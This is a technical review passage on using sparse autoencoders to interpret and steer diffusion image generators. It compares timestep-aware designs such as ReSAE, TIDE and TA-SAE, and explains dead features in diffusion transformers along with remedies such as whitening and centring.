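Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*) looked at whether individual features keep their meaning across timesteps in a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A timestep is a number indicating how noisy the network's input is, here from about 1,000 for pure noise down to 0. For each feature, they found up to three timesteps at which it was most often among the 20 strongest. At each of these timesteps, they used gradient ascent to adjust a starting image until it activated the feature as strongly as possible.

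One feature produced diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right at all three timesteps, and the training images that activated it had only this diagonal arrangement in common. Another produced human figures at timesteps 621 and 381 but plain images at 121, which could be absorption. However, the adjusted images reached an activation of only 1.8 at timestep 121, compared with 6.7 at 621, so the procedure may have failed to find a good image.

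### Four ways to train on a sequence

The simplest design is to train a separate SAE for each step. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained one for each combination of step and block in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each SAE can adapt to its own noise level, but feature 12 at one step has no built-in connection to feature 12 at another, so researchers have to match the features afterwards.

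A second design pools the activations from all steps and trains one shared dictionary on them. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, did this with 50 steps of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the dictionary still worked when they ran the generator for 100 steps. Each feature has one fixed direction throughout, but they scored its relevance to a concept separately at each timestep. (Surkov and colleagues went further and reused features from one-step SDXL Turbo in generation with several steps.)

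The third design also shares one dictionary but gives the SAE the timestep as an extra input. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for diffusion transformers. Other researchers have applied it to transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing an activation.

The fourth joins the activations at one position from all denoising steps into a single long vector and trains an SAE on that. Each feature is then a sequence of directions, one per step, with a single strength for the whole sequence. This makes it easy to follow a feature over time, but the encoder needs the activations from every step, so it can compute the strength only once the image is finished.

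| Design | Same feature at every step? | Can its direction change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE per step | no | – | Tinaz and colleagues |
| One shared dictionary | yes | no | Cywiński and Deja |
| Shared dictionary with timestep input | yes | no, but its input is adjusted | Huang and colleagues |
| One dictionary over whole trajectories | yes | yes | Yeung and colleagues |

### The layout in the first step

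Tinaz and colleagues studied how early the final picture is visible in the features. They trained SAEs with 5,120 features on the updates from three blocks at or next to the U-Net's bottleneck, at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps.

They labelled the features with the names of objects rather than asking a language model for descriptions. They generated the finished images for 40,000 prompts and used a chain of vision models to name and outline the objects in them. They then turned each feature's heat map into a mask by keeping the positions above a tenth of its scaled range. A feature got an object's name if its mask and the object's outline had an IoU (overlap score) above 0.5. A feature could get several names, which they summarised by averaging the names' word embeddings (vectors that are close together for words with related meanings).

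The researchers used these labels to predict where an object would appear. At each position, they computed a word embedding from the most active features. The positions where this embedding was similar enough to that of a noun in the prompt, such as "church", formed the predicted mask for that object. They tested these masks on 5,000 new prompts.

In the bottleneck block, the average IoU was already about 0.26 at the first step. These activations come from the first pass through the network, before the sampler has removed any noise, when the network's own estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognisable. The prediction is rough, since an IoU of 0.26 means that two areas of equal size overlap by about 41%. Some of that overlap could also arise because the main object in an image is often near the centre.

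If the sampler adds no fresh noise during denoising, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the image, so the information about the layout exists from the start. The experiment shows that the network begins to work out the layout in the first pass, in a form that sparse features can capture.

Prediction accuracy levelled off by the middle step, although the features kept becoming more specific. The predicted mask for a church covered the whole building at the middle step but left out its doors and windows at the last, probably because the doors and windows had their own features by then. Tinaz and colleagues also think the automatic outlines they scored against were often less accurate than the late predictions. If so, the scores understate the accuracy of those predictions. The layout was visible in all three blocks, so for layout they did not find the strong specialisation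 between blocks that Surkov and colleagues described in SDXL Turbo.

With ten active features, the SAE for the block on the enlarging path explained less of the variance at the last step (44.0%) than at the first (57.7%), even though the layout was easier to predict at the last step. At the first step, activations from the unprompted pass were easier to reconstruct, with 71.4% of the variance explained, but gave worse predictions of the layout. Higher explained variance therefore doesn't show which step or pass has the most informative features about the image.

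The labels also became more distinct. From the first step to the last, the objects listed under one feature became more alike (similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.66), while the lists for different features became less alike (from 0.43 to 0.34). Both scores depend on labels taken from the finished image. An early heat map that only roughly covers an object will pick up stray labels, so the change may partly reflect early uncertainty about position rather than vaguer early concepts.

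### Which edits work at which stage

To find out whether the features affect the image, Tinaz and colleagues changed them in the bottleneck block during three stages: the first 40% of denoising, the next 40% and the last 20%. In one experiment they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. If $C$ is the set of features labelled with the object and $f_c$ is the direction of feature $c$, the edited update at position $(i,j)$ is:

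$$\Delta h'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta h_{ij} + \beta_{ij} \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter} \\ \Delta h_{ij} - \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The strength $\beta_{ij}$ is larger at positions where the features are more active overall. The experiment covered ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and used a segmentation model to check whether each object's centre of mass was in the intended quarter of the image.

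In a second experiment, they added one feature at every position to change the style or setting of 1,000 images. They chose features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the CLIP similarity between the image and the feature's label by any amount.

| Stage | Object in intended quarter | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS from original |
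|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |
| Chance | 25% | – | – | – |

(The paper's running text swaps the early and late figures for style success. These follow its table.)

Edits made early in denoising move objects, while late edits do no better than chance at moving them. In the middle stage the objects are already in place, and stronger edits replace objects instead of moving them. When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into a book.

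The edit strength differed between stages, though, with a base value of $\beta$ of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. The early edits needed a high value, perhaps because the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted pass carry information around the edited block. Stronger edits might have moved more objects in the middle stage, but the edits at 400 already distorted the image.

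Random changes might raise the similarity about half the time, so the style percentages of 69% and 78% are weaker results than they look. The average gain separates the stages better, since it is about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two. The LPIPS column helps explain the smaller gains. Early style edits changed the image a lot, but mostly by rearranging the scene, and late ones changed only small details of texture.

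Separate dictionaries were also inconvenient in this study, because editing the same style at each stage meant finding the feature with the closest label in each dictionary. The cartoon feature was number 1722 in all three, which suggests that the training runs started from the same random weights. The features for the other two styles had different numbers in each dictionary.

### Adding the timestep as an input

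Huang and colleagues trained a shared dictionary for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. Activations from noisy and nearly clean images have different distributions, and their plain SAEs learned slowly. They therefore adjusted each activation $x$ according to the timestep $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and the shift. Its initial weights come from the layers that adapt the transformer to the timestep. The SAE can then use one dictionary for activations whose size and offset differ between steps, which suits the long later phase that Yeung and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion. A scale and a shift can't help much if the generator starts representing a concept along a different direction.

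They also trained versions on a random sixteenth of the image positions. This table gives the results for dictionaries of 73,728 features, averaged over the blocks:

| SAE | Training error | Validation error | Validation cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain, sampled positions | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| With timestep | 0.0031 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| With timestep, sampled positions | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

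Cosine similarity compares the directions of the original and reconstructed activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the improvement in similarity comes from sampling positions. Once positions are sampled, adding the timestep raises the similarity only from 0.962 to 0.964, although it reduces the validation error by 19%. The error is about four times as high on new images as on the training images.

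These reconstructions are close, but the SAEs use many features. They are set to 5% sparsity. If this means that 5% of the features are active, each position uses about 3,700, compared with 10 to 160 in the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained. A description with thousands of active features is hard for a person to read, even if each feature has a clear meaning.

Huang and colleagues also generated images with reconstructed activations in place of the originals. They measured FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. FID rose from 7.30 to 7.45 with an SAE given the timestep and to 7.93 with a plain SAE, and the images followed the prompt less well in both cases. For FLUX.1 Dev, the SAE given the timestep barely changed FID, from 10.09 to 10.13, but a score for matching the requested colours fell from 0.612 to 0.549. With the plain SAE,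 the colour score fell to 0.489. So the timestep helps here too, but reconstruction still loses information that FID barely reflects.

The researchers sort the features into three levels. The "3D" level has features for near, far and shadow. At the class level, an eagle activates features for birds, flying and beaks, and a Rococo building activates features for houses, windows and doors. The "semantic" level covers details and their position, such as where the beak is in the image. To find the features, they collected 1,000 images for each target, averaged the activations in the second-to-last block and looked for the features that matched best. They supplied the three levels themselves, and their evidence for the hierarchy is a set of examples. These show that the dictionary contains features of these kinds, but not how many of its 73,728 features fit any of the levels.

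In a preprint, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) describe a sudden change in the sparse features at the timestep when contours form. They take this as support for the idea that generation moves from coarse to fine. Their training loss includes a penalty on differences between consecutive timesteps, $\lVert F_t - F_{t+1} \rVert^2$, which favours smooth changes, so a sudden change despite the penalty is somewhat more convincing.

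### Training on what a prediction misses

Much of an activation carries over from the previous denoising step, so a plain SAE trained on whole trajectories uses its features to describe this repeated content. To avoid this, Yeung and colleagues' residualized temporal SAE (ReSAE) removes the easily predicted part of each activation before training.

They took activations from the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of the 50 steps, about ten steps apart, and standardised them. Let $a_0, \dots, a_5$ be the activations at one position. For each transition they fitted a linear prediction, with a small penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, and kept what it missed:

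$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 5$$

The SAE receives $(a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$, with each part rescaled so that none dominates. This loses no information, because one can start from $a_0$ and recover each later activation in turn by adding its residual to its prediction.

For example, suppose each step has one value, which is predicted to be 0.9 times the previous value. A new detail with strength 1 appears at the third step and then fades as predicted. The raw trajectory is (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73), but the residual trajectory is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A plain trajectory SAE has to represent four nonzero values, while ReSAE has to represent only the one at the step where the detail appeared.

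The same point follows from the loss. Let $e_i = a_i - \hat a_i$ be the error in the reconstructed activation at step $i$. The offsets $b_i$ cancel, so the error in the residual is $e_i - W_i e_{i-1}$. Leaving out the rescaling, the two SAEs minimise:

$$\text{plain: } \sum_{i=0}^{5} \lVert e_i \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{ReSAE: } \lVert e_0 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert e_i - W_i e_{i-1} \rVert^2$$

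If an error at one step carries forward exactly as the linear prediction expects, the plain loss counts it at every later step, while ReSAE's loss counts it once. Training on residuals is therefore the same as training on raw trajectories with a different measure of error. Yeung and colleagues prove this in general and predict from it that ReSAE will reconstruct the changes better and the raw activations worse, and that each of its features will belong mainly to one transition.

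ReSAE and the plain trajectory SAE each had 3,840 features, of which 50 on average were active per trajectory. ReSAE explained more of the variance in the residuals than the plain SAE (0.31 versus 0.18), but less of the variance in the raw activations (0.47 versus 0.58). Its advantage on the residuals grew over time. At the last transition, ReSAE still explained 0.25 of their variance, while the plain SAE explained 0.03 and so described almost nothing new that happened there.

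How well ReSAE reconstructs the raw activations depends on whether it can use the true activation from the previous step. When both methods rebuild the whole trajectory from the sparse features alone, ReSAE's early errors carry into later steps. When each step can start from the true previous activation, the linear prediction alone explains 0.67 of the variance. Adding the plain SAE's features raises this to 0.72, and adding ReSAE's features instead raises it to 0.76.

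The second prediction also held. In ReSAE, 64% of features undergo at least three fifths of their change at a single transition, compared with 4% in the plain SAE. But this measure relies on the same linear predictions used to train ReSAE. When Yeung and colleagues instead compared each feature's directions at neighbouring steps, the gap narrowed to 59% versus 37%.

A feature that is active mainly at one stage of denoising may not have a clear meaning. The published examples include an early feature for women as the main subject, a middle one for house fronts with a lawn or driveway, and a late one for necklaces on display busts. Of eight shortlisted late features, only the necklace feature had top images that shared a single object. Six of the eight were active mostly along the border of the image.

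### Can the features show when the prompt changed?

Yeung and colleagues then tested whether the features could be used to tell when something new entered the image. They took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one about a cat and one about a tiger, started generating from the first prompt, and switched to the second at one of four points. They compared the features with those from an image that kept the first prompt and averaged the differences over the edited object. They then trained a linear classifier to identify from these averages which of the four points the switch happened at, a task where chance is 0.25.

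| SAE | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Raw variance explained | Residual variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Plain trajectory SAE | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| One SAE per step, on residuals | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One shared dictionary | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

When all features are used, separate SAEs for each step are best at predicting the denoising step, because each feature belongs to only one step. With only the five most informative features, they perform about as well as ReSAE. Unlike separate SAEs, ReSAE lets a researcher follow one feature through the whole process without matching features across dictionaries.

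An early switch changes the image more than a late one, so a classifier could predict when the switch happened from the size of the difference. When the researchers scaled all differences to the same length to remove this clue, the plain SAE's score fell to 0.27, close to chance, and ReSAE's rose to 0.54. The activations themselves scored 0.60, so ReSAE's features keep most of the information about timing.

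Yeung and colleagues also estimated the time of the prompt switch without a classifier. For each image, they added up the time profiles of the five features that changed most, weighted by how much each had changed. With ReSAE, this gave the correct transition in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the plain SAE, which almost always gave the first transition. As a control, they used the second prompt from the start, and ReSAE correctly gave the first transition for 260 of 290 pairs.

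ReSAE's advantage over the plain SAE shrank as the dictionaries grew. It was too small to distinguish from zero when the dictionaries had 15,360 features and the classifier used all of them. Five features were also almost no help in identifying the kind of edit. ReSAE did not clearly improve steering either, since most differences between the designs were within the margin of error for the same amount of change to the image.

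Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from a class label rather than a prompt. They switched the label at one of three points and compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE that had the same number of parameters. With five features, ReSAE identified the switch point with an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the TIDE-style SAE (chance is 0.33). With all features, ReSAE reached 0.80 and the TIDE-style SAE 0.51.

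The size of the change was much more predictive in this model. A classifier that used only the size reached 0.90 with the TIDE-style SAE and about 0.85 with ReSAE, better than either did with all its features. When the classifier used five features and the size was removed, the two SAEs performed equally well. The experiment shows that the method works on a transformer, but its evidence that ReSAE's features record timing better is weaker than that from the Stable Diffusion test.

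### Keeping a feature's meaning stable

*TA-SAE* addresses absorption and splitting. Its trajectory-aware SAE learns one dictionary for all steps and a persistence coefficient for each feature. Training penalises high-persistence features for changing between neighbouring timesteps, but lets low-persistence features appear briefly so that they can represent short-lived parts of the denoising computation. Unlike ReSAE, TA-SAE keeps a separate set of feature strengths for each step.

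On activations from block 18 of FLUX.1 Dev, the method reduced absorption and splitting and made the features' meanings more stable over time, with no loss on the standard measures of SAE quality. This result comes from one block of one generator. The penalty could also hide real changes in how a generator represents a concept, because it favours features that persist. The learned coefficients should reduce this risk if training assigns low persistence to the right features.

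## What is different about diffusion transformers?

When Shabalin and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE on FLUX.1, more than 99% of its features died. Surkov and colleagues had used much the same training method on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net, and got no dead features. The failure was easy to miss because the FLUX.1 SAE still explained over 60% of the variance.

Diffusion transformers differ from U-Nets in several ways that affect SAEs. Their blocks all have the same width, many of the blocks process text and image in separate streams, their normalisation depends on the timestep, and most of the variation in their activations can lie in a few dimensions. The last two are the most likely causes of the dead features. But the comparison with SDXL Turbo doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Surkov and colleagues trained on what each block adds, whereas Shabalin and colleagues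 trained on the residual stream, which also contains everything that earlier blocks added.

### Equal blocks and two streams

Researchers have little to guide their choice of layer in a diffusion transformer, because its blocks lack the changes in resolution that suggest where to look in a U-Net. Shabalin and colleagues ran many of their experiments on block 18 of FLUX.1's first series of blocks because it is halfway through the model's parameters.

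That first series has 19 "double-stream" blocks, which keep separate weights for image and text. The 38 "single-stream" blocks that follow process all the vectors together as one sequence (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026, *DifFRACT*). For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the image stream has 1,024 positions and the text stream has 512.

Researchers therefore have to choose a stream as well as a layer. Shabalin and colleagues used only image activations. They compared vector lengths in the two streams and found that the text vectors suddenly become much longer at the last double-stream block, so one normalisation would not suit both streams. Mazur and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. They left out the single-stream blocks because they lacked the resources to train the 38 extra transcoders these would have needed. The layout also varies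 between transformers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, has 24 double-stream blocks and no single-stream ones.

### Normalisation that depends on the timestep

A diffusion transformer has to behave differently on a noisy input and a nearly clean one. Many designs do this with adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN), in which a small network turns the timestep $t$ and the prompt or class label $c$ into three vectors: a scale, a shift and a gate. If $z$ is the residual stream at one position and $D$ is the block's computation, then in simplified form:

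$$\hat z = \bigl(1 + \text{scale}(t,c)\bigr) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(z) + \text{shift}(t,c)$$

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \text{gate}(t,c) \odot D(\hat z)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each dimension has its own multiplier. If the gate is large in one dimension, the block adds large values to that dimension at every position, whatever the image contains.

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a few fixed dimensions in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX have far larger activations than the rest, at all image positions and throughout the layers. In Stable Diffusion 3, one of them is dimension 810. These "massive activations" occur where the gate peaks. Their size depends mainly on the timestep and hardly changed across 1,000 prompts. An earlier paper, *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025),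 found that they grow steadily as the model removes noise.

Deleting these dimensions would make SAE training easier, but the generator uses them. When Gan and colleagues disrupted them, the images lost textures and small details but mostly kept their objects and layout. Disrupting the same number of other dimensions had much less effect. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports that the same dimensions can also carry semantic content from one prompt to another. The two papers differ on whether these dimensions matter mainly for detail or also for meaning, but in either case a dictionary that ignores them is incomplete.

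Where researchers record activations may also matter. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) compared activations before and after AdaLN and found that the normalisation greatly reduces the massive ones and makes the boundaries between parts of an object clearer. Shabalin and colleagues recorded the residual stream, before the next block normalises it.

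The transcoders of Mazur and colleagues take the normalised activations as input, but these still change with the timestep, so the researchers also gave each transcoder the timestep, as Huang and colleagues had done with SAEs. Without it, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The text vectors change during denoising even though the prompt stays the same, because the generator applies a different scale and shift to them at each step and joint attention mixes in information from the changing image.

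### High explained variance with few live features

Shabalin and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on images that FLUX.1 Schnell generated in one step at 256 by 256 pixels. Each training run used 30 million activations. Without normalisation, fewer than 1,000 features stayed alive, and the auxiliary loss for dead features made no real difference. The live features seemed interpretable.

The researchers found that the first few dozen principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variation) accounted for most of the variance, which they considered unusual for a text model. These directions also lined up with individual dimensions of the activation. The researchers suggested that these dimensions might encode CLIP image embeddings, the noise or the position in the image. The later work on massive activations makes the AdaLN gate another plausible source.

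A made-up example shows how such an SAE can explain most of the variance. Suppose an activation has 1,000 numbers, of which 20 have a variance of 100 and the other 980 have a variance of 1. An SAE that reproduces the 20 perfectly and ignores everything else explains

$$\frac{20 \times 100}{20 \times 100 + 980 \times 1} \approx 67\%$$

of the variance. It has described 2% of the dimensions.

The same imbalance produces dead features. With random initial weights, some features happen to line up with the high-variance directions. Their scores vary widely, so they often make the top $k$. The other features' scores stay small, so they rarely or never do.

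### Whitening the inputs

Shabalin and colleagues solved most of the problem by whitening the activations before training. They took the first few batches and computed a rotation $W$ that turns each activation $h$ into its principal components. They then subtracted the mean of each component and divided by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde h = \frac{W h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the components, and the division is elementwise. The SAE trains on $\tilde h$. Reversing the steps maps a reconstruction $\tilde h'$ back to FLUX.1's own space as $W^\top(\sigma \odot \tilde h' + \mu)$.

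After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so features no longer gain a large advantage from pointing in a high-variance direction. In the made-up example, an SAE that captures only the 20 large dimensions would now explain 2% of the variance instead of 67%, so training can reduce the loss much further by capturing the rest. In FLUX.1, the share of dead features fell from over 99% to under 30%.

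Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of each original dimension, without the rotation, worked about as well. That makes sense if the high-variance directions already line up with individual dimensions. But the study did not report results for subtracting the mean alone, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from equalising the variances.

A drawback of whitening is that an error in a direction that barely varies counts as much as one in a direction with a thousand times the variance, and some of the low-variance directions may be mostly noise. Explained variance also measures something different in the whitened space, so it can't be compared directly with explained variance in the original space.

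### Are the FLUX.1 features easier to read than neurons?

The researchers tested the whitened SAE on block 18, with 64,000 features and $k = 64$, and compared its features with individual neurons from the generator's feed-forward layers. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and judge. The explainer received several images that strongly activated a feature, with the active areas painted blue, and described what they had in common. The judge received one similarly highlighted image at a time and scored from 0 to 1 how accurately the description matched the highlighted pattern. The researchers prompted the judge to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low scores.

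SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, as did features from ITDA, a related method that builds its dictionary from recorded activations. However, a few neurons scored extremely well. They were active over connected areas of the image with a consistent meaning, so some concepts seem to have their own neurons in the generator.

This is moderate evidence that the features are easier to interpret. The test used only strongly activating images, so a feature could score well even if it often missed its concept or responded more weakly to unrelated things. Shabalin and colleagues also warn that the test may favour features that represent simple properties such as colour. The test also excluded features that never activate, so a dictionary with 1,000 good features and 63,000 dead ones could get an excellent score.

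### Features that are dead before training starts

High variance in a few directions is one cause of dead features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, identify a large average activation as another, often more important cause. They studied 454 model-layer combinations, mostly from language, vision and biology models, but including 37 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

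At the start of training the SAE's offsets are usually zero, so a feature's score is the dot product of its encoder weights $w$ with the activation $h$. If $\mu$ is now the average activation in the original space, one can split the score in two:

$$w \cdot h = \underbrace{w \cdot \mu}_{\text{the same for every input}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (h - \mu)}_{\text{changes with the input}}$$

Suppose one dimension of the activation is always close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a score of about 10 from that dimension alone, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. The other dimensions typically change these scores by only about 1, so the first feature is active on every input and the second is never active.

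Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ now lists the standard deviations of the original dimensions. With random initial weights, the constant part of the score varies from feature to feature about $\gamma$ times as much as the changing part varies from input to input. Over $N$ inputs, the changing part of a feature's score reaches at most about $C$ standard deviations, where $C \approx 4.26$ for 100,000 inputs. This leads to two approximate formulas:

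$$P(\text{score never positive}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value, and $t_k$ is the level that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed. With 8,192 features and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, the formulas predict that about 20% of features never have a positive score and that 94% never make the top 64, so they are dead before the first training step.

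On real activations, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for features that never had a positive score and 0.89 for those that lost the competition. The formulas assume normally distributed scores, so more features survive than predicted when a few inputs produce extreme activations.

Training can in principle fix this by learning the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which the SAE subtracts from each activation, but it does so far too slowly. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the offset accounted for less than 0.3% of the average activation after 100,000 steps. Many features were no longer excluded by the top-$k$ selection, but most of these ended up with permanently negative scores instead. The auxiliary loss can't revive such features because it also applies a ReLU before using them, which may be why it helped so little on FLUX.1.

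The remedy, called centring, is to set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the average activation before training. In layer 4 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 61.4% of the features were dead at the start, meaning they never made the top $k$. With centring, no layer of that model had dead features at the start. In JumpReLU SAEs, centring reduced the share of features dead after training from 67.7% to zero.

Simon and colleagues recommend centring the activations on their geometric median rather than their mean. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, so a few extreme ones barely move it. For most models the choice made no difference, but in one layer of the image encoder DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the initial share of dead features from 57.6% to 91.7%, whereas centring on the geometric median eliminated them.

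Centring helps less when a few directions hold most of the variance. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and centring lowered the initial share of dead features only from 96% to 73%. Whitening lowered it to zero. Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variance, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions in the activation. The rule isn't exact, since centring was enough for layer 4 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where the figure was 1.8%.

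Both causes may have contributed in FLUX.1. Whitening removes the average and equalises the variances, so we can't tell from its success which cause mattered more. The short training probably contributed too.

### A survey of 150 dictionaries

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested centring much more widely on image generators. They trained SAEs on two transformers that generate an image in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, using the residual stream after blocks 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 (counting from zero). They combined three SAE types (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) with five ways of preparing the input: no change, centring on the mean, centring on the geometric median, normalising each activation separately, and dividing all activations by one number. This produced 150 dictionaries, each with 18,432 features for activations of length 1,152.

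They report two measures besides explained variance:

- Utilisation is the share of features that were active at least once in the last 256,000 training activations before the chosen checkpoint.
- Evidence coverage is the share of 184 randomly sampled features that are active in at least 64 of 1,000 test images. It indicates how many features a person could study from a good set of examples.

The most extreme case was an uncentred TopK SAE on block 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt. It explained 99.97% of the variance using about 280 of its features (1.5%). Only one of the 184 sampled features had enough example images.

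The 99.97% may be partly due to how the paper defines explained variance. It measures the variance of all activation values around a single overall mean, so constant differences between dimensions count as variance to explain. Suppose again that one of 1,000 dimensions is always 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a variance of 1. An SAE that returns only the constant would score 99.9% on this measure but zero on the usual one, which compares each dimension with its own mean. The high figures for early layers are therefore not comparable with the 73.7% that Surkov and colleagues measured in SDXL Turbo.

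Centring raised utilisation in every matched comparison. These are medians over the ten combinations of generator and layer, calculated from the paper's full results:

| SAE type | Utilisation, no change | Utilisation, centred on mean | Coverage, no change | Coverage, centred on mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 9% | 45% | 9% | 41% |
| TopK | 64% | 99% | 48% | 75% |
| JumpReLU | 3% | 6% | 3% | 6% |

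Centring on the geometric median gave similar results. Dividing all activations by one number did not help TopK, whose median utilisation was 55% with the division and 64% without it. According to the theory of Simon and colleagues, this is because the division shrinks the average and the variation by the same factor, so $\gamma$ stays the same.

TopK did best by a wide margin, but the comparison favours it somewhat. Only the TopK SAEs had the auxiliary loss for dead features. They also had exactly 64 active features per position, while the JumpReLU SAEs had between 51 and 226. In the uncentred JumpReLU SAE on block 26 of SANA-Sprint, 218 of the roughly 520 features in use were active at a typical position, which is not very sparse. Simon and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE with no dead features on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the poor results here may be due more to the training set-up than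 to JumpReLU itself.

Xu and colleagues measured each feature's coherence by using DINOv3 to compare its example image patches. The centred JumpReLU dictionaries scored slightly higher than the centred TopK ones (0.234 and 0.225), but that score covers only the few JumpReLU features with enough examples.

Features that are active often score better on both new measures. A feature for tigers could work perfectly and still fail the coverage test, which requires it to be active in 6.4% of ordinary images. On block 14 of SANA-Sprint, the centred TopK dictionary had 75% coverage. When the researchers looked for 64 active images among 10,000 instead of 1,000, 99% of all the dictionary's features qualified. The utilisation window is also short. It contains as many activations as 250 SANA-Sprint images or about 62 Nitro-1-PixArt images, far fewer than the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues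 used to decide whether a feature was dead.

Depth mattered as much as the type of SAE. In all 30 matched pairs, block 26 had lower explained variance than block 2 but higher utilisation. For centred TopK on SANA-Sprint, explained variance fell from 99.6% to 85.4% while coverage rose from 18.5% to 99.5%. Coverage did not always rise steadily with depth. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it dropped from 75.5% at block 8 to 52.2% at block 14 before rising to 97.8% at block 20. An SAE can therefore perform very differently on blocks of equal width, although these measures don't show whether the blocks represent different kinds of things.

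Centring also failed to fix block 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, where it raised utilisation from 1.5% to 7.4% but left coverage at 0.5%. An L1 SAE centred on the geometric median did better, with 12.5%. The five input settings did not include whitening, an obvious thing to try given that Simon and colleagues found concentrated variance in the early layers of several other models.

### What to redo for each architecture

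The basic SAE needs little change, since the same linear encoder and decoder with TopK between them have produced usable dictionaries on both U-Nets and transformers. The input has to be prepared separately for each layer of each generator, because the mean and spread of the activations differ. One batch of activations is enough to estimate $\gamma$ and the effective rank. The sensible default is to centre the activations first, and to whiten them if many features are still dead.

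Shabalin and colleagues mostly used one-step generation and Xu and colleagues used it throughout, so a single average could describe all their training data. When generation takes many steps, an average over all of them will be wrong at most steps if the massive activations grow during denoising. A separate average for each step can correct for this, as can the timestep-dependent shift that Huang and colleagues gave their SAEs.

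Researchers also have to choose the layer and stream again, and the survey suggests training at several depths before settling on one. L1 and JumpReLU need extra tuning because the right strength for their sparsity penalty depends on the activations. Xu and colleagues tuned it separately for each generator, layer and input setting, but the number of active features still drifted outside the intended range in some full runs. TopK avoids this problem, which saves a good deal of tuning on a model with 57 blocks.

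## Can the features be used to control images?

Adding a feature's direction during generation, which researchers call steering, can change the colour, material or texture of something in a picture, and sometimes the object itself. Steering works less reliably when the prompt has little to do with the feature, and removing something is usually harder than adding it. Much of the evidence comes from automated tests of whether an edit worked, so the results depend on what those tests measure.

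### Adding a feature to part of an image

Surkov and colleagues built an app, SAEPaint, in which a user paints over part of an image and chooses a feature and a strength. The app edits the block's update as in their tests of single features, but adds the direction $f$ with the same strength $\alpha$ at every painted position, where the mask $M_{ij}$ is 1, and not elsewhere, where it is 0:

$$\Delta h'_{ij} = \Delta h_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij} f$$

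A negative $\alpha$ weakens the feature.

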